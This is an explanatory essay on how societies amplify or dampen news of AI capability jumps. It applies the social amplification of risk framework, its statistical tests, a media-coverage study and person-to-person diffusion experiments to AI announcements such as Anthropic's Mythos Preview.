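# How society amplifies or dampens news of a major AI capability jump

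## What social amplification of risk means and why an AI announcement can trigger it

The social amplification of risk is the process by which people and institutions strengthen or weaken messages about a hazard as they pass them on. As a result, a society's response can be far larger or smaller than experts' estimates of the harm would suggest. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) named the process and proposed a framework to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause intense public concern and heavy economic losses, while people almost ignore others that kill in large numbers. The researchers developed the framework to study hazards such as nuclear plants and chemical waste. Announcements by artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories now raise the same question, since some lead to emergency meetings and new laws and others to almost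 nothing.

Indoor radon, an invisible, odourless radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is a good example of a hazard that people ignore. It causes about 21,000 lung-cancer deaths a year in the United States, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Prevent Lung Cancer by Testing Your Home for Radon* (2025). *Comparing Communication Methods to Increase Radon Knowledge and Home Testing*, a randomised trial of ways to publicise the danger, reports that about one American home in 15 has more radon than the agency recommends, yet 82% of housing units have never been tested. Part of the reason may be how officials describe it. *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a survey on radon in Spain, points out that they present radon as natural, which makes it seem a slow, background danger with nobody to blame and no political fight attached. At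 the other extreme, radioactivity from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably killed no one, yet the accident brought stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power.

Conventional risk analysis has trouble with both cases because it multiplies the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, so society should be indifferent between them, but hardly anyone is. People also weigh whether they chose the hazard, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could become a catastrophe. Kasperson and colleagues attributed some of this to bias, but argued that some of it reflects legitimate concerns that the multiplication leaves out, such as fairness.

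The framework's two main terms, amplification and attenuation, are neutral. Amplification is the strengthening of risk signals and responses as they pass through society, and attenuation is their weakening. *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception*, a study of tweets about masks, defines a risk signal as a message about a hazard that affects how serious or manageable people think it is. Without attenuation, no one could get through a day full of small dangers. Amplification can make a society take account of harms that the technical assessment missed, such as lost confidence in an institution.

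### How a signal changes on its way

Amplification happens at two stages: while information about the hazard travels, and again when society responds to it. The places where a signal changes are amplification stations, meaning any person or body that receives a risk signal, alters it and passes it on. The 1988 list has seven:

- the scientist who assesses the risk and communicates the result
- the institution that manages the risk
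- the news media
- activist organisations
- opinion leaders within social groups
- personal networks of friends, colleagues and other peers
- public agencies

*The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) counts social media platforms, along with newspapers and broadcasters, as stations that relay news of a risk. Every recipient is also a small station, since people interpret what they hear before they repeat it.

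The idea comes from communications theory and treats a message as having layers. A report on air pollution, for example, has a factual layer (a government agency measured that a factory emits so many milligrams a day), an inference (the emission threatens health), a value judgement (it exceeds the permitted level) and perhaps a symbol ("big business"). A station that relays the report can transform the message without altering the facts by changing one of the other layers. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols is the most powerful way to do this. The source also matters because listeners judge it together with the message. They take a statement from a group of Nobel laureates more seriously than a press release from the nuclear industry.

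The framework proposes that each station handles a signal about a risk in seven steps. Suppose a mayor receives a report about a solvent in the town's wells. The first step is filtering. Most reports that reach the office go unread, but this one gets through. The mayor then decodes it, working out what the units mean and who took the samples. Next comes inference, usually by rule of thumb. If a neighbouring town had a poisoning scandal last year, the danger will seem more likely because the example comes easily to mind. The mayor attaches values to the conclusion, such as putting children's health before the cost of a treatment plant, and then tries the interpretation out on colleagues and neighbours, who may confirm it or laugh at it. The mayor then forms an intention, either to tolerate the risk or to move against it or whoever manages it. The last step is to act, which can mean deciding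 to do nothing. If the mayor holds a press conference, it sends out a new signal, and the sequence starts again in everyone who watches.

Filtering can begin before information reaches outsiders. In 1984 the EPA was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, at a time of great public anxiety about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air. Journalists, politicians and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer from contaminated food and water, but nothing about exposure through the air. An AI laboratory does the same kind of early filtering when it decides which tests to run on a new model and which results to publish.

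### What makes a signal stronger

Most people never see a reactor leak or a toxic-waste site in person, so they depend on information about them. Kasperson and colleagues identified four attributes of information that may strengthen a risk signal.

The most obvious amplifier is the volume of coverage. Heavy coverage of a hazard draws attention to it and away from other hazards, reminds people of earlier failures and makes new ones easier to imagine, largely regardless of whether the stories are accurate. Balanced coverage may not help much, because a reassuring paragraph may not cancel a frightening one. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Volume differs somewhat from reach, however. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food-safety report, cites an argument by the risk researchers Wardman and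 Löfstedt that social media can spread a message further without amplifying the risk proportionally.

Public disputes among experts work differently. They make listeners less sure of the facts, more doubtful that anyone understands the hazard, and less trusting of official spokespersons. The 1988 paper says this is likely to increase concern if people already fear the hazard. If they don't, a dispute could just as well give everyone a reason to wait, and it is often unclear whether people already fear a new AI capability.

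Dramatisation makes an event memorable. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, headlines such as "Thousands Dead!" made people see nuclear power as potentially more catastrophic. Symbolic meaning refers to the associations a word has, which vary between groups and may not be what the speaker intends. Nuclear energy makes people think of mushroom clouds, a waste facility of a dump, and solar power of warmth.

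All four are plausible, but Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the attributes had received no deeper consideration until Ram and Webler's study of offshore wind disputes in the United States, published in the same journal issue. The attributes are best read as a checklist of things to look for.

### How society responds

The framework describes four pathways by which a response can start once information arrives. The first is heuristics and values: nobody can analyse every danger, so people use shortcuts, and their values decide which risks seem important. The second is group relations. A risk gets more attention and more heated language when it becomes a campaign issue or a sign of which side someone is on in a conflict between social groups. It also draws in new partisans, whose loyalties then keep them from changing their opinions when new evidence appears. A third is stigma,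 a lasting negative image of a technology, place or organisation that leads people to avoid it. The usual example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with buried chemical waste.

The remaining pathway, signal value, matters most for AI. Signal value is what an event seems to reveal about future danger, apart from the harm it has done. A train wreck may kill many people yet disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands trains and the wreck reveals nothing new about them. A small accident in a reactor or a genetic-engineering laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that the operators do not understand or control what they have built. Kasperson and colleagues listed five example events with potentially high signal value and the message people take from each.

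| Event | Message |
|---|---|
| A report that chlorofluorocarbons are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged |
| Regulators or company officials resign in "conscience" | The managers are concealing the risks and do not deserve trust |
| News that waste has migrated beyond a hazardous-waste site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists dispute the validity of an epidemiological study | The experts do not understand the risks |
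| Regulators state that a contaminant in the water supply involves only very low risks compared with other risks | The managers do not care about the people in harm's way and do not understand the long-term, cumulative effects of chemicals |

The messages in the table are illustrations, not survey results. Only the waste site involves anything like an accident. The other events are a piece of research, a resignation, an academic argument and an official attempt to calm people down. The resignation can convey that somebody with inside knowledge would rather leave than stay, even if it reveals no new fact about the hazard. The comparison with other risks may be accurate, but on this account it backfires because people who asked whether they were safe hear that their worry is a small one.

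### Ripple effects

The response to a risk can have ripple effects, which are consequences that spread beyond those first affected, such as new regulation, lost sales or distrust of a whole industry. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, had fallen by more than a quarter.

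Ripple effects can also spread from one technology to another. Kasperson and colleagues describe workshops in which Cox and colleagues asked members of the British public about methods for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Participants kept returning to fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, and to the complaint that "they told us it was safe". The earlier controversy had damaged their trust in assurances about a different technology. The workshops show that people made this connection in conversation and don't establish that it changed policy, but they suggest why one AI company's troubles might reduce trust in its competitors.

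The hazard itself can also change. Protesters who block a lorry carrying dangerous waste may raise the chance of an accident, and parents who refuse a vaccine raise the chance of infection for their own children and other people's. Something similar seems possible in AI, since rivals and criminals who hear that a system can perform a new kind of attack learn that it can be done.

### Why an AI disclosure is an unusual kind of event

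A capability jump is a rise in what an AI system can do, well beyond what most observers expected at that date, so identifying one requires a baseline. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the trend since early 2025 to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026. On about fifteen tests, most of which measured skill at exploiting software flaws, the model was roughly seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The size of the practical advance in finding flaws was unclear.

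A disclosure is an announcement, leak, resignation or outside discovery that makes a capability jump public. One jump can have several disclosures. For example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March, nine days before the official announcement, that *Fortune* had obtained an unpublished Anthropic post about the model and that the company was privately warning senior US officials about it.

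The 1988 framework can cover AI announcements, though it was plainly not designed for them. It defines a "risk event" as an occurrence that makes a risk apparent and sets off signals about it, and it includes discoveries of pollution and reports of exposure along with accidents. In those cases some contamination or damage has already occurred, but after a typical AI disclosure nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. Signal value, which in an accident comes on top of the deaths and damage, makes up nearly the whole event. It is also harder to check than a casualty count, because outsiders have to judge an unreleased model from what its maker publishes and what a few partners say. Epoch AI's estimate came out two months after the announcement, and it had to clear up confusion that arose partly because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of the model.

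Perhaps the closest parallel that involves no harm is an announcement that scientists have found signs of intelligence beyond Earth. *The Adaptive Communication Framework (ACF) for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Discovery* (2025) applies the social amplification framework to that case and predicts that a measured scientific statement could grow within hours into a social event with economic, religious and political effects. Nobody has yet made such an announcement, so the prediction rests on analogy.

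Astronomers who announced the discovery of aliens would not be selling them, but a company that announces a capability jump has usually built the system and hopes to charge for it. This makes its credibility harder to judge. Listeners discount a nuclear operator who calls its reactor safe, because the operator profits from reassurance. An AI company that calls its own product dangerous appears to speak against its interest, which people ordinarily find persuasive. But Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise how powerful a technology is. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, an associate of that University of Washington laboratory, who told the BBC that such talk is part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power"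 and draws attention away from the harm the companies already do. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and Epoch AI concluded that the cyber abilities of the Mythos models were more than hype. But the motive does mean that reasonable readers can disagree about whether a company's warning is an admission of danger or an advertisement.

An announcement can often be read as news of either a risk or a benefit. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". It also called them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws, reported the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks, wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and listed prices of $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A security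 agency, a defence ministry and an investor could each accurately pass on a different one of these points. Kasperson and colleagues, following Ram and Webler, note that stations can amplify benefits as well as risks, though researchers have seldom studied the amplification of benefits. This gap is serious for AI, because a huge response to an announcement might consist of alarm, of orders and investment, or of a government's resolve to build the same thing sooner.

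### One invented announcement, twice

Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model, working without human help in a test facility, took control of the type of equipment that doses chlorine in city water plants. Nobody was harmed, and the laboratory has told the equipment's manufacturer. It will delay the model's release for three months and meanwhile sell early access to water companies that want to test their defences.

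In one country, a university engineer who watched the test tells reporters that the model succeeded faster than the published summary suggests. The water regulator summons utilities to an emergency meeting, and news outlets cover the meeting all week, with photographs of a reservoir and a child holding a glass. A consumer group demands a ban. A popular broadcaster advises listeners to store bottled water. Listeners forward the advice to relatives, who by Thursday have heard it from several people they trust. On Friday the health ministry correctly states that the danger is far smaller than the danger from ageing pipes, but many people conclude that the ministry is not taking them seriously. Then a member of the laboratory's safety staff resigns. Within a month, legislators have drafted a licensing bill, insurers have raised premiums for water companies, and two hospitals have cancelled contracts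 for AI software unrelated to water.

In another country, the model, the test and the wording of the announcement are the same, but the engineer mentions that the test equipment lacked a safety lock that most plants have. The regulator refers the matter to a working group. A rival laboratory releases a popular product that afternoon, so editors give the water story four paragraphs on the business page, mainly about the price of early access. The consumer group is busy with a campaign on lead pipes, and the broadcaster jokes about companies that advertise by frightening people. Friends have nothing to forward to each other. No one asks the health ministry for a statement, and it doesn't issue one. The water companies feel no urgency about the manufacturer's repair when it arrives, and most leave it until annual maintenance.

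The framework deliberately offers no way to say which country responded correctly. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that there is "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". They reasoned that the flow of information and the public's response help determine how large a risk is and what kind of risk it is, so an analyst cannot subtract them to find the real risk underneath. In the case of the water companies, the equipment stayed open to attack for most of a year where the news faded, so the muted response helped create a physical danger. Critics reply that the framework still implicitly treats the experts' assessment as correct and society's response as a distortion of it.

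## Statistical tests of the framework and the dispute over whether it predicts

The framework lists many influences on how a society responds to a hazard but doesn't weight them, so the same invented announcement could lead to a licensing bill or a joke on the radio. In 1992 Ortwin Renn, William Burns, Jeanne Kasperson, Roger Kasperson and Paul Slovic tried to estimate weights by comparing 128 hazard events statistically in the *Journal of Social Issues*. All but Burns had helped to write the 1988 paper. In *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993) fitted a fuller model to 108 events, using the same kinds of measurement.

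### Turning a public reaction into numbers

The researchers found their events in the index of the *New York Times*. Almost all took place in North America between 1976 and 1987. The researchers took roughly equal numbers from six classes of hazard. The hazards included vaccines, mercury releases, plane crashes, smoking, carbon dioxide and nuclear accidents. Some events were accidents, and others were only reports of a possible danger, which could be included before anyone had been harmed.

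A physicist, a chemist and a geographer at Clark University agreed on scores for each event's exposure (the number of people it could harm), casualties, affected area and property damage. Where a news report gave no figures, they inferred them. To measure press attention, the team searched the Nexis news database and counted the follow-up stories, the days between the first and the last, and the days until half of them had appeared. The number of follow-up stories per event ranged from zero to 2,064 and averaged about 95.

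Students at the University of Oregon stood in for the public. They read a shortened version of each story, such as "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination". They rated how strongly it suggested that the people in charge manage such risks badly, how much danger it implied others face from similar events, and how likely it was to lead them to sign a petition, give money or join a group. A second panel, of twelve specialists in risk analysis, journalism, law and politics, then scored each event's political and economic impact from 0 to 10. They worked in small groups over three rounds, and the researchers averaged the results.

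### What went with a large response

Burns and colleagues combined these measures in a path model, a set of linked regression equations in which one variable can influence another directly or through other variables. The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely events differ from the average. The path from news coverage to societal impact has a coefficient of 0.32, so an event one standard deviation above average in coverage tends to be 0.32 standard deviations above average in impact, if the other influences on impact stay the same.

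In the model, an event's scale (exposure and area combined), property damage and casualties all raise news coverage, with coefficients of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.28 respectively. Public response, which combines worry with the intention to act, depends on scale (0.44), the perception that managers are incompetent (0.42) and the danger people expect from similar events (0.24). Coverage (0.32) and public response (0.50) then raise societal impact. Together with small direct effects of casualties and damage, they account for about 62% of the variation in impact.

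The model has no path from casualties to public response, because the team removed it as statistically insignificant. The students' worry had a correlation of 0.42 with exposure, 0.56 with area and −0.04 with casualties. On a scale that ran to 8, a collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people scored 1.15 for willingness to act, while the discovery of the pesticide ethylene dibromide in flour and pancake mix scored 5.08. Renn and colleagues had also found, across the 128 events, that exposure predicted perceptions and responses better than casualties did. A plausible reason is that a casualty count describes what has happened to other people, while readers can judge from exposure whether they could be next. The Tylenol poisonings, in which someone put cyanide in a common painkiller, harmed relatively few people but seemed to threaten anyone with a bottle at home. Burns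 and colleagues cite one estimate that the poisonings cost the maker's shareholders $2.11 billion and other drug companies about $4.06 billion.

The number of news stories about an event had a correlation of about 0.67 with its socioeconomic impact, but the 1992 analysis found no direct link between news volume and people's intention to act. These results can't show that newspapers influence politicians and markets without influencing the public, because every student read the same short description of an event whether it had produced no follow-up stories or two thousand. For many students, that description may have been the only news of the event they ever saw. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they could not estimate the path from coverage to public response, and that leaving it out probably made the direct effect of coverage on impact look too large. The panel may also have inflated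 that effect if its members judged an event's impact partly by how much they remembered reading about it.

In the 1992 data, the blame that people attached to an event correlated at 0.84 with their wish for follow-up coverage. People were reacting to the same brief description in both cases, which may have raised the correlation, but the result fits the common observation that a story with a culprit seems unfinished until someone is held accountable.

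To test the model, Burns and colleagues repeated the exercise with new students and twelve new panel members. The table gives each influence's total effect on societal impact, including both direct and indirect effects. The researchers published the first-round totals. The second-round totals come from multiplying their published coefficients along each route and adding the results.

| Influence on societal impact | First round | Second round |
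|---|---:|---:|
| Public response | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Scale of the event | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| News coverage | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Property damage | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Perceived incompetence | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Casualties | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Expected future danger | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Public response and news coverage matter a great deal in both rounds. Casualties rank near the bottom in the first round, but in the second they are level with perceived incompetence and slightly above scale. The common summary that deaths hardly matter is therefore too strong. The second round supports the narrower claim that deaths add to an event's impact directly and through the news, but not by making people more worried or more willing to act.

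*Media Coverage of Hazard Events* (Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues, 1996) used what is evidently the original set of 128 events to test whether emotional content explained how much coverage an event received. Only objective information, such as the number of casualties or the level of damage, had a significant effect. The paper also compared full newspaper stories with bare factual summaries and found that the stories were on balance less emotional, even for nuclear and toxic hazards. These findings agree with the model's paths from casualties and damage to coverage, but they fit poorly with the idea, common among engineers and present in the 1988 list of amplifying attributes, that the press inflates risks by dramatising them.

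### A software-breaking AI on the same scales

Suppose a company announces an AI system that can break into software on a billion computers, but it has kept the system to itself and nobody has been attacked. To illustrate the model, we can guess how this event compares with the average event in the database. Its scale might be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Casualties are at the bottom of the range, which might be only half a standard deviation below the mean because most events had few. Property damage might be a full standard deviation below. Perceived incompetence might be one above, because there is a company to blame.

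Using the first-round coefficients, the estimated public response is 1.36 standard deviations above average (0.60 × 1.5 for the total effect of scale, plus 0.46 × 1 for incompetence). Estimated news coverage is only 0.07 standard deviations above average, because the lack of deaths and damage cancels most of the effect of scale. Estimated societal impact is about half a standard deviation above average. These estimates suggest a worried public, unremarkable coverage and a moderately large effect on politics and business. Given the 0.84 correlation, people who blame the company will probably also want to hear what happens next.

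Suppose people think the company has behaved well, so perceived incompetence falls from one unit above average to one unit below. Public response drops to 0.44 and impact to roughly average, although the system is just as dangerous as before. The database has real examples of this contrast. When a manufacturer voluntarily recalled candy bars after tests found salmonella, students gave it 2.96 for incompetence, among the lowest scores of all, compared with 6.60 for the pesticide in flour.

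A forecast of this kind deserves little confidence. Even if the guesses are accepted, the second round's coefficients halve the impact predicted in the first version, to about 0.25. The ratings came from students at one American university, who reported what they would do rather than what they had done. A panel judged the impact, and nobody measured lost sales or counted new laws. The events were not a random sample, and Burns and colleagues advised readers to treat the estimates as describing these events more than hazards in general. The coverage came from the newspapers and broadcasters of the 1980s.

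The hazards were also physical, which makes exposure hard to score for AI. People who live near a leaking waste dump are already exposed to it, but a billion computer users would be exposed to an unreleased AI system only if somebody released, stole or copied it. Anyone scoring the announcement would have to choose between a billion people exposed and none. High exposure also does not guarantee a response. A report on radon in American homes received the database's maximum exposure score of 9, but most American homes still have not been tested for radon.

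### Can the framework be wrong?

The most common complaint about the framework is that it can explain any outcome afterwards but can't predict one. Whether or not a hazard causes an uproar, the framework can attribute the result to some station having amplified or attenuated it. *It was like the Titanic* (2019), an essay from the James Hutton Institute in Scotland, adds that the framework allows both processes to make a risk worse, amplification by spreading its consequences and attenuation because nobody deals with it.

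Researchers who tried to use the framework for forecasting ran into the same difficulty. In a project for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, researchers tried to derive testable hypotheses about what triggers amplification and concluded that the framework needed new concepts to have predictive power (HSE, 2001). They proposed looking for "critical points", at which the direction, speed or strength of a hazard's public image changes significantly. Cantor and colleagues found that the framework helped them understand why the public response to the American opioid crisis stayed muted until 2011 while the warning signs grew. They valued it as a way to organise the history, but it could not show whether society's response was appropriate, and they did not think it could have predicted the failure.

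The framework's defenders concede much of this. The 1988 paper called its proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework", and the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, with the same lead author, states that it is a framework and not a predictive theory of social outcomes. They argue that it can be useful without predicting, because it helps researchers form hypotheses, arrange qualitative evidence and plan communication. That is a reasonable defence of a research tool, but it gives little help to an official who wants to know whether an announcement will still be in the news a few days later.

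Particular hypotheses drawn from the framework can fail, so the stronger claim, that nobody can test it, goes too far. Casualties could have turned out to drive the students' worry, and emotional content could have turned out to explain coverage in Freudenburg and colleagues' analysis, as the framework's stress on dramatisation would suggest. But the framework does not supply the hypotheses or the size of any effect, so a failed test counts against only one version of it. Burns and colleagues also did not test whether the model could forecast the response to an event outside their set. Their second round used new raters but the same 108 events, so it could show only whether the ratings were stable.

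### Amplified compared with what?

The word "amplified" implies a baseline. Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised this objection in 1988, in the same journal as the original paper, and it has persisted. Researchers can't show that a risk gets too much attention unless they know how much would be right. They can count mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter, but, as the James Hutton Institute essay points out, they still need to know how many are too many. Its author is a less nervous flyer than his or her partner, a statistician, and wonders which of them has the wrong amount of fear. The author also considers the terms political, because calling a risk amplified discredits the people who worry about it, while calling it attenuated is a way to demand action.

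Pidgeon and Barnett (2013), in *Chalara and the Social Amplification of Risk*, answered the objection for British officials who had been surprised by the alarm over a fungus that kills ash trees. They called it a "first order mistake" to assume that the true risk is low and the public misinformed. In most crises the science is too uncertain to provide a baseline, and public concern may be as much about a landscape or an agency's competence as about the hazard itself. Even when a reaction seems plainly excessive, that judgment can depend on viewpoint. During Britain's mad cow epidemic, a beef boycott looked prudent to shoppers, who could easily give up beef, but wildly disproportionate to farmers, for whom it was a potential disaster.

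Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett also propose an answer. They would study how people come to see each other's responses as amplified, instead of asking whether those responses are amplified. Kasperson and colleagues treat this as resolving Rip and Rayner's critique. It does, but it also turns amplification into an accusation that one party makes against another, so it is no longer a quantity that a model could predict. Kasperson and colleagues' review also still describes amplification as intense concern about hazards that experts assess as relatively low in risk, which makes expert assessment the baseline again.

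For most practical purposes, an analyst need only name a comparison, such as the same hazard a month earlier or other hazards with similar exposure, and claim only that the response was larger or smaller than in that case. This doesn't show whether people were right to worry, but analysts can seldom determine that for a new AI capability anyway.

### Newspapers are not relays

The term "station" suggests that a signal arrives at a newspaper, grows or shrinks, and leaves. *After amplification* (Murdock, Petts and Horlick-Jones, 2003) identified this account of the media as a core, unresolved question for the framework. The same researchers' earlier report for HSE, *Social amplification of risk* (2001), examined how British newspapers and television reported risk during the first half of 1999 and how members of the public interpreted that reporting. Journalists interpreted risks and tried to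 reflect their audiences' concerns, while audiences combined the news with personal experience and what they knew from elsewhere. The public was therefore both a source of the coverage and its audience, and the report judged that the framework failed to give a coherent account of either role.

The objection about power follows from this one. Pidgeon and Barnett say that in a crisis, governments, opposition parties, campaigners, companies, scientists and the media fight over how to frame the issue. A diagram of stations shows them all as similar boxes. For AI, it would show a laboratory, a newspaper and a regulator side by side, though only the laboratory has the model and can decide who may test it.

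Defenders reply that the diagram always had feedback arrows and that nobody should take it for a full description. That is fair, but the arrows do not show who can withhold information or whose version prevails. Kasperson and colleagues admit that researchers have worked more on measuring coverage than on explaining how it changes perceptions, and that they have rarely studied government actors. Their review cites new work on city officials responsible for climate resilience, who choose to amplify or attenuate messages depending on whether their audience is in denial or panicking. It also cites Cantor and colleagues' finding that the framework includes too little about economic incentives. The diagram also predates social media platforms, whose software promotes some messages and hides others. Kasperson and colleagues ask whether amplification by software is really social.

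### Twenty years of risk news

Much of the evidence for the framework comes from case studies of nuclear accidents, food scares and epidemics. Researchers chose many of these cases because the response was large. A collection of only amplified cases cannot show what separates an amplified hazard from an ignored one, because a feature the cases share, such as a frightening image, may also be present in many ignored hazards. The database of the early 1990s partly avoided this problem by covering whole classes of hazard and including events that got no follow-up stories, although every event in it had appeared in the *New York Times* at least once.

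Bryce, Dowling and colleagues made a much larger attempt in *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025). They compare the usual case study to a spotlight, because its researchers search for a term such as "swine flu" or "opioid" and so find a great deal about that one subject. They instead searched 17 national US news outlets for articles containing "risk" and at least one other general term, such as "harm", "threat" or "safety", from a glossary published by the Society for Risk Analysis. After removing duplicates and irrelevant material, they had 271,854 articles from January 2000 to July 2021.

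Software then sorted the articles by the words that tend to occur together, producing 32 usable topics that the researchers grouped into seven categories. Domestic affairs took up nearly a third of all risk news, while technology and the environment had about 6% each. For each category, the team removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends from the daily article counts and looked for days with abnormally heavy coverage. They found 237 such days. To count as a signal event, a story had to produce at least two of them within 30 days, with at least 15 articles on each day.

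Only 14 events qualified as signal events, including Hurricane Katrina, the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, the financial crisis, the Fukushima nuclear accident and several stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Together they accounted for about 3% of the articles. They lasted 40 days on average, ranging from 2 to 169 days. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, both often used as case studies, did not qualify. The only signal event in technology in two decades was the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The data breaches at Target, Yahoo, Equifax and Sony, probably the closest events in the collection to an AI system that breaks software, received only moderate coverage.

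Two stories, the "war on terror" and COVID-19, spread far beyond the category in which they began. During COVID-19, risk news rose by 72% overall, and even the sports and entertainment pages filled with news of the virus. Coverage of other risks, such as opioids and women's health, fell as the pandemic took over, though the opioid crisis continued. Bryce and colleagues call this crowding out and believe they are the first to demonstrate it with data. A risk signal can therefore weaken for reasons unrelated to the hazard or to how anyone described it.

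Bryce and colleagues also addressed the baseline problem, since they measured each event against all other risk news and made no claim about how much coverage the danger deserved. But they measured only coverage, not whether readers became more worried, and they left out local news and social media. Their method also favours sudden events, because removing gradual trends removes much of the attention to a danger that builds up over years. The collection would not have included an article about a startling new AI ability if the article never used the word "risk". It also could not include hazards that no journalist wrote about, so the most thoroughly attenuated risks are still missing.

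## Laboratory experiments on warnings passed from person to person

The framework treats friends and relatives as amplification stations, but neither Bryce and colleagues, who counted articles, nor Burns and colleagues, who gave every student the same short description of an event, followed a warning from one person to another. Psychologists can observe that step with a diffusion chain, a laboratory version of the children's game of telephone. The first participant reads some source material and passes it on to a second, who hasn't seen it. The second tells a third, and so on. Researchers record every version, so they can see where in the chain a fact disappeared or a new one was added. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised the method in 1932 with a Native American story, which his British participants gradually altered to fit their own culture.

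### Ten people talk about triclosan

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used the method to study a hazard, triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent that almost none of the participants had heard of. They ran 15 chains of seven to 12 people and analysed the first ten positions. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it face to face with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on along the chain.

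Across all the conversations, the researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information. In a typical chain, the first conversation included 30 of them, the next only 13 of those 30, and the last three, all distorted. Participants introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Losses were heaviest at the first two links. After that, each piece had about a one-in-five chance of disappearing at each link, whatever kind of information it was. The chains also diverged, with one coming to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. At the first position, an average of 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another chain's, and by the tenth this had risen to 87%.

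Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. In the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the number of alarming statements falls to about 24% of its starting level by the tenth position, and the number of reassuring statements to about 11%. Most participants made the message more alarming, but others made it more reassuring, and the direction tended to match the participant's own opinion of triclosan. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, and the researchers measured those opinions after the conversations, so the conversations may have shaped the opinions.

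A later experiment makes that explanation less likely. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), 146 people read articles about triclosan and wrote a message to inform someone else. This time the researchers measured concern beforehand, and it still predicted how negative the message would be (correlation 0.29). This is close to a replication, but of a single link rather than a whole chain. Unstressed participants mostly dropped neutral statements, so their messages were more opinionated than the articles but no more one-sided, with about 3.3 negative statements for every positive one, compared with about four in the articles. This complicates the idea that people always make bad news worse. Participants who had just done a stressful public-speaking task passed on less negative information, and their own concern rose by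 11 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 points for the others.

Listeners moved towards what they heard. In the model that Moussaïd and colleagues used, risk judgements run from 0 to 1, and so does the message, scored by the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. The listener closes a fixed fraction of the gap:

new judgement = old judgement + 0.45 × (message − old judgement)

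Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that scores 0.8 would move to about 0.53, a little under half of the gap. The observed judgements were 0.14 lower than this formula predicts, possibly because the "old judgement" was a rating of concern about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally. The gap between the message and the old judgement had a correlation of 0.55 with the change in judgement, but part of that correlation comes from subtracting the old judgement from both. Popovic and colleagues estimated that unstressed people moved nearly the same fraction of the gap, 0.43, and stressed people only 0.23.

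Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this process over many retellings. Each simulated person hears the message, shifts their view by the formula, and then adds or drops statements at random, with the odds tilted towards their own view. A balanced message soon became alarming in a group of worried people and left them as worried as before. In a group of calm people it became reassuring. After 50 retellings most messages were strongly one-sided, and some supported the opposite of their original view. When both the message and the group were neutral, a few chance changes early on could turn the message alarming or reassuring.

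The model therefore produces dampening as readily as amplification. The real participants leaned towards concern from the start, with an average of 0.65, which may be why alarm prevailed in the laboratory. The experiment had no chains of only calm people, so the evidence for drift towards calm comes from individuals who softened the message and a simulation in which nobody looks anything up. If the model is roughly right, the same AI disclosure should grow more frightening among people who already distrust the technology, and turn into a story about hype among those who think the companies exaggerate.

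### Nuclear power and food additives

Some hazards may be more prone to this drift than others. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared nuclear power, which people dread, with food additives, which they dread less. Dread here means how strongly people associate a hazard with catastrophe and lack of control. The 154 participants, mostly in their early twenties, wrote messages online in seven chains of eight positions for each topic. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words of documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements.

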